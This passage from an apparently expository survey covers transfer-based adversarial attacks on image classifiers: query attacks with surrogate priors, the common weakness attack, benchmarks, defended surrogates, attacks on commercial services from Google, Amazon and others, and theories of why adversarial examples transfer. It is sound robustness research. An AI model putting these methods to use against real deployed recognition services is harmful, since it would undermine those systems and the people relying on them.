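With 50 queries on an image of this size, the attacker should ignore the surrogate if $\alpha$ is below about 0.002 and rely on it entirely if $\alpha$ is above about 0.019. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the best $\lambda$ is about 0.013, and the mixed estimate reaches a cosine similarity of about 0.0146, slightly higher than with queries alone. A surrogate's gradient can therefore be more useful than 50 queries even when it is almost perpendicular to the victim's.

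The attacker does not know $\alpha$ but can measure it with few queries. One query along $v$ gives the victim's slope in that direction, and dividing that slope by the length of the victim's gradient gives $\alpha$. Cheng and colleagues estimate the length from the slopes in ten random directions, which is typically accurate to within about a fifth, and they repeat this estimate only every ten steps.

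They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image and an average (root-mean-square) change of about 8 pixel levels. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack. Every method in it succeeded at least 97.7 per cent of the time. "Coarse directions" are random patterns made of blocks of equal pixels, which earlier work had used to shrink the search space.

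| Victim | Random directions | With surrogate | Coarse directions | Coarse, with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

With fully random directions, using the surrogate saved 61 per cent of the queries against ResNet-50, its close relative, and 43 per cent against Inception v3. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.05 saved only 22 per cent against Inception v3, so adjusting it at each step helped. The best $\lambda$ also fell as the attack went on, because the surrogate's gradient was less useful further from the original photograph.

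The results differed for defended models, where the team used the blurred gradient of its translation-invariant attack. Against random resizing and padding, the surrogate raised the success rate from 19.5 to 60.4 per cent. Against Tsinghua's own denoiser, it raised the rate only from 50.3 to 51.4 per cent, whereas coarse directions without any surrogate reached 83.7 per cent. In these tests the denoiser was apparently vulnerable mainly to coarse patterns in general, which fits the frequency explanation for why blurred attacks had beaten it.

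*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) reports that a stronger targeted transfer attack gave Cheng's method a significantly better prior in every transfer case tested.

### Weaknesses that several surrogates share

The group's other line of work is on attacks that need no queries. In 2017, Dong averaged the logits of several surrogates with little theory to explain why that helps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, tried to work out which image an attacker with only a few surrogates should look for. Their common weakness attack (CWA) minimises $L = \log p(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the correct class, so a flat maximum of the usual loss becomes a flat minimum of $L$.

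Let $p_i$ be the point nearest to the image $x$ at which model $i$'s loss is lowest, and $H_i$ the matrix of second derivatives there. Near $p_i$, the expected loss over all models is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_i(p_i), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big]$$

Chen and colleagues leave the first term alone, because local optima in neural networks tend to be about equally good, and limit the second:

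$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H_i\rVert_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The first factor is small where the loss is flat, and the second is small where the models' optima lie close together. The team calls a point with both properties a common weakness. Suppose two models have their optima for one pixel at 2 and 10, with a curvature of 0.5. An image halfway between them is 4 from each, so its loss is ½ · 0.5 · 4² = 4 above the minimum on both models. With optima at 5 and 7, its loss would be only 0.25 above the minimum. The attacker cannot move a network's optima, but each network has many, so the attacker can look for a region where the optima of different networks nearly coincide.

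Since the attacker cannot compute the distances directly, the team replaces them with another bound, in which $g_i$ is the gradient of model $i$ and $M$ is the largest squared norm of any $H_i^{-1}$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x-p_i\rVert_2^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i \cdot g_j$$

This turns the search for nearby optima into a search for gradients that align. The theory is better read as a motivation for the algorithm than as a guarantee. The left side of the bound cannot be negative, so the bound can hold only where the dot products sum to zero or less, for example where the surrogates' gradients cancel out. The two aims also conflict, because flattening the loss shrinks $H_i$ and so enlarges $M$.

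Each iteration of CWA with momentum has three stages:

1. Compute the gradient of the averaged logits and take a small step the wrong way, making the attack slightly worse. Continuing from this bad neighbour favours flat regions, much as RAP does.
2. Visit the surrogates one after another. At each, compute that model's gradient at the current point, scale it to length 1, add it to an inner momentum total and take a small step.
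3. Add the whole displacement since the start of the iteration to an outer momentum total, and move the real image by the sign of that total.

The second stage favours agreement because each gradient depends on the step before it. With two surrogates and plain steps of size $\beta$, the first moves the image by $-\beta g_1$. The second model's gradient at the new point is about $g_2 - \beta H_2 g_1$, so the total displacement is

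$$-\beta(g_1+g_2) + \beta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

If the order of the models is random, the last term averages to $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2)$, which points toward where the two gradients agree more. Averaging both gradients at a single point does not produce this term.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on the contest's 1,000 images with a budget of 16 and ten steps. Their six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks (a ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT-S12). The 31 victim models included ordinary networks, adversarially trained ones and other defences.

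On some victims, the agreement stage gave much larger gains than the flatness step. Against an adversarially trained XCiT-L12, a larger relative of one surrogate, the momentum attack on averaged logits succeeded 19.8 per cent of the time. The flatness step raised this to 26.9 per cent, the agreement stage alone to 71.0, and the two together to 71.7. Chen and colleagues explain that when an attack averages the logits, the four ordinary ResNets outweigh the one surrogate that resembles the victim. The flatness step gave smaller gains, but did so whether or not the victim resembled a surrogate. Much of CWA's success against robust models therefore comes from exploiting a surrogate closely related to the victim, as Tsinghua's 2017 tests on ensemble-trained networks had also done.

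CWA computes twice as many gradients per step as the momentum attack, but the team reports that it still performed better when it ran for only five steps. Combined with SSA, a strong attack from 2022, CWA fooled DiffPure, a recent defence that purifies the image before classifying it, 97.5 per cent of the time.

The method also worked on object detectors, which locate things in a picture. The team optimised one patch on two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and pasted it into every test photograph. On six other detectors, mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, averaged 12.4 with the CWA patch and 37.4 with a patch that averaged the two models' losses. The same paper and a follow-up study also tested the attack on Google's chatbot Bard.

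### From contestant to organiser

By 2021 the group was helping to run contests itself. Dong, Pang, Su and Zhu co-wrote *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) with researchers from the online retailer Alibaba and from RealAI, a company that Dong and Zhu also list as an affiliation. Unrestricted attacks have no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The group also built ARES, a benchmark for measuring robustness.

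Alibaba and Tsinghua also launched a contest on white-box attacks against defended models at the CVPR 2021 computer vision conference, according to one of its entrants in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022). Such a contest does not involve transfer attacks.

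## How well the attacks do when compared on equal terms

By 2026 researchers had published more than a hundred transfer attacks, and the papers introducing them usually reported that they beat earlier ones. The papers used different photographs, surrogates and victims, so their results can't be compared directly. In February 2026 Xiaosen Wang and seven co-authors reran the attacks under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Members of the team had invented several of the attacks they tested, including PGN and variance tuning (which Wang developed with Kun He), but another group's method scored highest.

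### One surrogate, thirteen models

The team built its adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, using the 1,000 development images of the 2017 contest, a budget of 16 and ten steps. It tested them on eight ordinary networks, four convolutional (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). It also tested them on five defences: an adversarially trained network, Tsinghua's denoiser, randomised smoothing and two purifiers, NRP and DiffPure. NRP is a network trained to clean images, while DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model.

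The table gives success rates in per cent. The team's published averages include the ResNet-50, so the third column gives averages recalculated from the results for the other twelve models. Translation invariance and random resizing were added to MI-FGSM. OPS, from 2025, attacks many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image.

| Attack | Published average, 13 models | Average without the surrogate, 12 models | Adversarially trained network |
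|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3 | 28.7 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 40.6 |
| Translation invariance | 38.8 | 33.9 | 41.7 |
| Input diversity (random resizing) | 49.6 | 45.6 | 41.4 |
| Variance tuning | 52.7 | 48.8 | 41.9 |
| PGN | 70.6 | 68.2 | 49.0 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 90.4 | 60.9 |

When the surrogate is excluded, FGSM beats I-FGSM by 7 points. The 2016 belief that one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones therefore still holds for a single surrogate, even on newer networks. Adding momentum improves I-FGSM by more than 11 points, but this puts the attack only about 4 points ahead of FGSM. The momentum figures look reliable, because those for Inception v3 and ViT are within about 2 points of what Tao and colleagues measured under similar conditions.

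Translation invariance, which blurs the gradient, adds less than a point to momentum's average because large gains on some victim models are mostly offset by large losses on others.

| Victim | MI-FGSM | With translation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 13.3 | 32.3 |
| Tsinghua's denoiser | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| NRP | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| ViT | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Visformer | 26.2 | 23.2 |
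| PiT | 22.5 | 16.5 |
| Swin | 28.1 | 19.0 |
| MobileNet v2 | 53.4 | 46.9 |

Blurring more than doubled the success rate against DiffPure. This fits the frequency explanation, since adding and removing noise should destroy fine patterns more thoroughly than smooth ones. Blurring did not help against NRP, another purifier. It made three of the four transformers harder to fool, and the blurred attack fooled Swin about as often as FGSM did.

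### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

Nine of the benchmark's 19 gradient-based attacks from 2022 or later scored below variance tuning, a 2021 method, and two of those nine also scored below MI-FGSM. Among attacks that transform the image, DEM, a 2020 method that averages gradients over several resized copies, scored 68.1 per cent, and seven of the 15 later attacks did worse.

An attack that scores lower than variance tuning can still be useful, because variance tuning needs so much computation. IE-FGSM, one of the nine, averages two gradients per step and scored 43.1 per cent, which is 5 points more than momentum for twice the computation. Variance tuning gains 14 points over momentum but needs about 20 times the computation.

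The team also attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 at once. Plain ensembling, which weights the models equally, averaged 66.8 per cent, and Tsinghua's common weakness attack averaged 59.7 per cent. Both averages include the four surrogates. On the other nine models, the averages were 52.2 and 43.2 per cent, a slightly wider gap.

Tsinghua's paper had reported the opposite result, but much of its gain came from adversarially trained surrogates that resembled the victims. The benchmark is good evidence that the common weakness attack does not generally improve on equal weights, but it used only ordinary convolutional surrogates, so it did not test the setting where the attack did best.

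In the benchmark's own averages, only one of four attacks that adapt the weights or regularise the gradients beats plain, equally weighted ensembling, by 0.3 points. The other three, including the common weakness attack, do worse. The averages therefore do not support the benchmark team's conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that all four attacks outperform it. MBA, which fine-tunes a surrogate once and then draws many slightly different versions of it to attack, did clearly better at 74.1 per cent.

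### Why the papers disagree

Part of the explanation is which attacks a paper chooses for comparison. An attacker can use random resizing, variance tuning and a better loss function together, so beating an attack from another category proves little. The team found that several papers on image transformations had compared their methods with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker. It recommends comparing attacks within a category, then checking how well they combine with attacks from other categories.

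The victim model's weights also affect the measured success rate. Torchvision, a widely used software library, has released new ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and networks with these weights resist attacks better. The same attack will therefore have a higher success rate in a paper that uses the old weights.

Some researchers never save their adversarial examples as images. An attack computes with fractions, so it may change a pixel value by 6.4 levels, but an image file stores whole numbers and rounds the change to 6. A real attacker normally has to send a file, so the team recommends saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing it. PNG preserves the rounded values, while JPG compression alters them again, so a paper should state which format it used.

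The benchmark gives every non-targeted attack ten steps but does not limit the number of gradients per step, so some attacks can use more computation than others. OPS benefits most from this. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) write in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that OPS and L2T, another high scorer, need significantly more computation than attacks that use a single transformation. They were proposing a competing attack, but the description of OPS supports their claim. The benchmark team asks researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, but leaves this out of its own tables. The 91.2 per cent is the best result for ten steps, and another attack might win if all had the same computing time.

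### Ordinary errors that count as successes

The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including those the victim would have given to the unaltered photograph. This matters most for the adversarially trained network. FGSM, I-FGSM and variance tuning are very different attacks, yet all score between 39 and 42 per cent against it, and the lowest rate for any non-targeted attack is 38.4 per cent. These figures suggest that the network's error rate without an attack, which the tables do not include, is about 38 per cent.

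If so, the momentum attack raised the error by only about 2 points. It made the network misclassify fewer than 4 per cent of the images it would otherwise have got right. OPS did so for a little over a third of them, far below the 60.9 per cent in the table. The pattern is the same for randomised smoothing. I-FGSM scored 26.2 per cent against it and MI-FGSM 27.4, so most of both figures probably comes from images it would misclassify without an attack.

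These errors also inflate the averages. I-FGSM's published average is 27.7 per cent, of which 7.7 points come from the surrogate and another 5.1 from the adversarially trained network and randomised smoothing, both of which the attack hardly affected.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, distinguish success rates computed over all images, over only those the victim classifies correctly, and over only those that both surrogate and victim classify correctly. They measured one effect at 10.3 points over all images and 12.1 over the images each victim classified correctly. The choice of photographs also affects the success rate. Over all images, their momentum attack fooled a ViT 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent in the benchmark, although both used a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps. Jiang and Chen used ordinary ImageNet validation photographs,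 which classifiers get wrong more often than the contest's preselected images, even without an attack. This probably explains much of the gap.

### Surrogates that are themselves defended

The benchmark's attacks did poorly against the adversarially trained network, but nearly all of them used ordinary surrogates. An attacker can also download defended models and build adversarial examples on those. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026; first released November 2025) tested this with nine attacks and 181 models, using a budget of 8 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. It also measured each group of victims' error without an attack, so that ordinary errors can be subtracted. The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points. Its defended surrogate is the one of middling robustness.

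| Surrogate | Victims | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Defended | Undefended | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Undefended | Defended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Defended | 9.0 | 4.2 |

An attacker does best with a surrogate of the same kind as the victim, defended or undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the strongest attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error by 4.6 points, and the strongest from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that testing with only undefended surrogates understates the threat to defended models by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. On both datasets, the strongest attack from a defended surrogate was variance tuning with Nesterov's look-ahead, a 2021 method, ahead of PGN and OPS.

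The damage to defended ImageNet models was still modest. Without an attack these models misclassified 28.3 per cent of the photographs, and the strongest attack raised this to 36.4 per cent. The robustness of the defended surrogate made little consistent difference. Attackers also gained little from knowing whether the victim had a defence. In a game-theoretic analysis where attacker and defender each choose a defended or undefended model, a defender who disclosed the choice lost at most about 1 point of accuracy. Most attackers in this game do well by using a defended surrogate nearly every time.

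Larger budgets make the effect much stronger. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with the ordinary versions. With a budget of 16 and a variant of the momentum attack, adversarially trained victims had an average accuracy of 48.09 per cent on images built on ordinary surrogates and 13.16 per cent on images built on adversarially trained ones. These accuracies also count errors the victims would make without an attack, but the victims are the same in both cases, so those errors cannot explain the difference.

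The studies disagree about whether defended surrogates work better than ordinary ones against ordinary victims. Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse, while Awad and colleagues found them somewhat better, with accuracy falling to 26.58 per cent instead of 32.88. Jiang and Chen also found them better when they ran MI-FGSM with a budget of 16 on two versions of ResNet-50 and tested it on four ordinary networks of other designs. Examples made on the adversarially trained version fooled these networks 76.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 44.0 per cent for the ordinary version. The results probably differ because Fenaux and colleagues used much smaller budgets, which may be too small to exploit a robust network's gradient, though the studies also used different attacks and surrogates.

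A defended surrogate can change which attack is best. Random resizing raised the success rate of attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 44.0 to 58.6 per cent, but lowered it from 76.0 to 65.7 per cent for an adversarially trained one. As a possible explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing distorts any network's gradient and is worthwhile only when the gradient is noisy enough to benefit from averaging. The effect nearly vanished on CIFAR-100, so it may not be general. Still, the benchmark's rankings come from attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and may not hold for a robust one.

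The benchmark results for DRA support the same conclusion. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to align its gradients with the distribution of the training data, then attacks it. It averaged 86.4 per cent, below OPS, but did better than OPS against the adversarially trained network (70.8 to 60.9) and randomised smoothing (85.7 to 69.4).

### Getting a particular wrong answer

Targeted attacks have improved greatly against ordinary networks. In 2017 Tsinghua's momentum attack succeeded less than a fifth of the time against unseen ones, even with six surrogate models and a perturbation budget of 48. The benchmark used one surrogate and a budget of 16 but allowed 300 steps. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent. The logit attack raises the chosen class's raw score directly, CFM mixes in features of other images, and the Everywhere method attacks many local regions of the image at once.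 L2T searches for the best combination of image transformations.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ViT | Tsinghua's denoiser | Adversarially trained network | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (2021) | 19.4 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CFM (2023) | 46.9 | 21.6 | 54.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| L2T (2024) | 79.4 | 41.5 | 86.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Everywhere (2025) | 44.5 | 23.0 | 56.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
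| OPS (2025) | 27.3 | 13.0 | 70.0 | 45.2 | 36.3 | 39.1 |

L2T had the highest average, 56.6 per cent, even though it was designed for non-targeted attacks. The benchmark team, however, credits Everywhere with the best results. Targeted transfer stays near zero against most defences. The denoiser is an exception, probably because it passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier and was not trained on attacks like these.

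OPS is the other exception, and its results are hard to believe. It made the adversarially trained network output the chosen label more often than any unseen ordinary network, the reverse of every other attack. The figures resemble rates for any wrong answer, so the team may have counted any wrong answer as a success against these defences, though this is a guess. The team does not discuss the anomaly, and writes that all the targeted attacks had limited effect on defences.

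Average success rates are even more misleading for targeted attacks. Plain ensembling on four surrogates averaged 26.2 per cent, but it did not exceed 0.9 per cent on any of the nine models outside the ensemble.

### Tests on commercial services

Commercial image-recognition services are a more realistic test because the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data. The services return several labels from their own vocabularies, each with a confidence score, so researchers must decide what counts as a successful attack.

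*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on services from Google, Baidu, Amazon and Alibaba. The researchers took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and listed by hand which of each service's labels matched each class. An attack counted as successful if no matching label appeared above a confidence threshold of 50 per cent for Google and Amazon, or 10 per cent for Baidu and Alibaba. The second column shows how often a service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

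| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 |

These figures are averages over all combinations with ResNet surrogates, so they reflect how well an inexperienced attacker would do by picking a method at random. None of the nine attack algorithms used momentum, and the surrogates learned only ten classes from about 500 images each. FGSM beat its multi-step version by 7 points, which is consistent with the 2016 results. The researchers warn against ranking the services by these figures, because they chose the classes and thresholds themselves.

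Stronger attacks did much better on Google's service. *StyLess* (2023) tested them with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 surrogate. A combination of momentum, blurring, random resizing and darkened copies changed the service's top label 75.6 per cent of the time, and the paper's new method raised this to 85.2 per cent. This criterion is generous, since the service may only have moved another correct description to first place.

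Targeted attacks also worked on this service. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested RAP on 500 photographs, again with a ResNet-50. A combination of older methods succeeded on 232 images (46 per cent) and RAP on 342 (68 per cent). An attack succeeded if the chosen class, or one with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere among the ten labels the service returned, even if the correct label was also there and ranked higher. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) includes a few examples that meet a stricter standard, such as an altered picture that the service labelled "American lobster", the chosen class, with a confidence of 0.89. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they don't give a success rate.

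## Why adversarial examples transfer between architectures

An adversarial image crafted using a ResNet-50 can change the output of a commercial service whose design is secret, yet the same attack may fail against a vision transformer trained on the same photographs as the ResNet. An explanation of transfer has to account for both results. Early explanations described a similarity between models, and most later ones propose a cause for it.

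### Similar decision boundaries

In one sentence of their 2017 paper, Dong and colleagues wrote that different models learn similar decision boundaries around an image, so a change that crosses one boundary also works on the others. The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the gradient of the loss always lies along the weight vector. Two linear classifiers with similar weights therefore have similar adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrates this with two classifiers that learned similar weights for telling 3s from 7s from different subsets of MNIST.

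Liu and colleagues found the same in networks that classify photographs. They mapped the labels the networks gave to points on a plane through one image, and the networks' boundaries lined up very well. They thought this partly explained why non-targeted attacks transfer, though one plane through one image is a tiny sample.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance from MNIST digits to models' decision boundaries. They moved from each digit in a straight line until a model's label changed, going in adversarial directions, towards the nearest digit of another class, and towards random images. In all three directions, for most pairs of models, the distance from the digit to the boundary was larger than the gap between the two models' boundaries.

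Their measurements on two neural networks show why a larger perturbation transfers better. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's decision boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the digit, and the victim's was 0.32 farther. Adversarial training of the victim widened this gap only to 0.63, so a perturbation of about 2.3 would typically cross both boundaries even then. The attack used 5, which changes each pixel of a 784-pixel digit by typically about 46 levels out of 255, far more than the limits used for photographs.

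Tramèr and colleagues also studied how many independent directions fool a model. If $k$ perpendicular directions each have cosine similarity $\alpha$ with the gradient, then $k$ can be at most $1/\alpha^2$, so a model that is fooled even by poorly aligned directions can have many of them. The researchers found 44 such directions per digit on a small fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the surrogate 99 per cent of the time and the victim 89 per cent. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, with only 2 of 15 transferring between them.

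Two further experiments in that paper help explain where the overlap comes from. In the first, the team perturbed images without a surrogate model, shifting each 3 towards the average 7 and each 7 towards the average 3. Accuracy fell from 98 to 39 per cent for a linear model, from 99 to 43 for a fully connected network and from nearly 100 to 76 for a convolutional one. Since an attacker can calculate this perturbation from the data alone, the weakness must come partly from the data.

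The second experiment shows that transfer can fail even when two models learn from the same images and both are vulnerable. On unmodified images of 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60 per cent of the time. The team then changed two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, which meant their product identified the digit perfectly. Only the quadratic model could compute this product, so it came to rely on these pixels while the linear model did not use them. Flipping the sign of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and the usual perturbation fooled only the linear one. An attacker had to add the two perturbations together to fool both models.

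### Gradient alignment and simpler surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the geometry into a formula. Suppose the attacker spends an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of the surrogate's loss $\hat\ell$. If the victim's loss $\ell$ is roughly linear nearby, it rises by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \cdot \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_2 \cdot \cos\big(\nabla_x \hat\ell,\ \nabla_x \ell\big)$$

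The size of the victim's gradient determines how vulnerable it is to any attack, and the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients determines how much of that vulnerability the surrogate can exploit. If a white-box attack would raise the victim's loss by 10 and the cosine is 0.3, the transferred attack raises it by 3. Tripling the perturbation budget would bring the increase to about 9.

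They also accounted for how much the surrogate's loss surface changes when the model is trained on a different sample of the same data, a factor the formula leaves out. If the surface changes a lot, an attack can end at a maximum that exists only in that surrogate.

To test this, they trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each victim and 5,900 different images for each surrogate. They compared simple and complex versions of several kinds of model, including support vector machines and neural networks. Attacks made on the simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, and did about as well when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the data. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's and victim's gradients also correlated with the share of white-box damage that the transferred attack achieved. Experiments on detectors of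 Android malware gave mostly the same pattern.

The result about simple surrogates fits the later search for flat maxima. It may also help explain why adversarially trained surrogates did so well at a budget of 16, since those networks tend to have smoother losses. Demontis and colleagues measured gradient alignment and could say that two models with aligned gradients share adversarial examples, but they could not say why models with different designs should have aligned gradients.

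### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

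$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose one feature agrees with the label by 0.8 on average and an attacker can shift it by 0.2. It still agrees by 0.6 after the attack, so it stays useful. A second feature agrees by 0.3, but the attacker can shift it by 0.5, which leaves −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the error on ordinary images. The claim is that photographs contain many fragile features like the second, which people cannot perceive, and that independently trained models learn similar ones.

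The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong label for each training image, for example by a fixed rule that turns every cat into "dog" and every dog into "horse".
3. Alter each image slightly until the classifier gives the wrong label.
4. Store the altered image with that wrong label, so that to a person the whole set looks mislabelled.
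5. Train a new classifier on this set only, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test images, in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
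| Altered images, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most striking because, under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned from the visible cats would label real cats as dogs, and would score below the 10 per cent that guessing achieves on CIFAR-10. The new classifier got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned to recognise dogs by the faint pattern the attack added towards "dog", and the same pattern must occur in real photographs of dogs.

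To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made such a training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. Adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set. This is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared fragile features, but also if some architectures simply resemble ResNet-50 more than others, whether or not the features they share are useful. Results from five architectures and one surrogate are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

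### The published replies

Three of the replies that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019 test the experiment directly. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examines whether the attack had added some ordinary, robust features to the images. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. On the randomly labelled set it reached 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test, so much of the accuracy in that row may not come from fragile features. On the set with the fixed rule it reached 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so leaked robust features do not explain the 43.7 per cent.

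Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a model can learn from wrongly labelled images even when they have not been perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its mistakes. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace interprets both experiments as distillation, in which a new model partly recovers an old one from its answers. If he is right, the perturbations carry information about the first classifier, not necessarily about real objects such as dogs.

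Nakkiran (2019) ran the most useful test in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built targeted examples that push one ResNet-18 towards the wrong label while keeping ten other ResNet-18s on the right one. The table compares them with examples from a standard iterative attack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8. All figures are in per cent.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
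| Surrogate gives the chosen wrong label | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| A freshly trained ResNet-18 gives the same wrong label | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Model trained on the examples, accuracy by the true labels | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Model trained on the examples, accuracy by the shifted labels | 40.4 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's examples fooled the surrogate almost every time but did not fool new models of the same design trained on the same data. A classifier trained on the examples, with the surrogate's wrong answers as labels, learned only from the visible picture and so labelled cats as dogs. These examples exploit quirks of one network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. He also showed that overfitting alone can produce such quirks, by training a network to tell noisy white squares from noisy black ones with a tenth of the labels wrong. A classifier for this task could withstand changes of 0.9, but changes of 0.01 flipped the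 trained network's answer on almost every test image.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They answered Wallace by pointing out that their result held when the new model had a different architecture, so what passes between the models must be features. They added that if Wallace were right, Nakkiran's images should also have taught the new model something useful, since the first classifier labelled them just as consistently, but they did not. This seems right, and it means Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because a new model can learn from the examples that transfer but not from those built not to. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal (2026)* keeps the distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly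 use fragile features.

### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

If models share features because the data contain them, adversarial examples should also transfer between very different architectures. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) tested transfer among three vision transformers, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer models, which are ResNets first trained, like the transformers, on a much larger image collection. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that both classified correctly, ran three attacks, including MI-FGSM, with a budget of about 16, and kept the highest transfer rate. The table averages their pairwise results by family, in per cent, leaving out each model against itself.

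| Surrogate | Transformer victims | Big Transfer victims | ResNet victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 59 | 33 | 37 |
| Big Transfer models | 10 | 26 | 18 |
| ResNets | 24 | 40 | 88 |

Transfer between families was low, even though the momentum attack reduced all seven models to zero accuracy when it had full access to them. Transfer within a family was sometimes low too. Adversarial examples made on one of the two Big Transfer models fooled the other only about a quarter of the time. Between a 12-layer and a 24-layer transformer, the rate was about 90 per cent. Between two versions of the 24-layer model, which take images of 224 and 512 pixels a side, it was only 65 per cent in one direction and 43 per cent in the other. Input size seems to matter more here than depth.

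In the table, images built on transformers also fooled the convolutional networks more often than images built on convolutional networks fooled the transformers. The cosine in Demontis's formula is the same in both directions, so by that formula the difference must come from the size of the victims' gradients or from the parts of the loss surface that a linear approximation misses.

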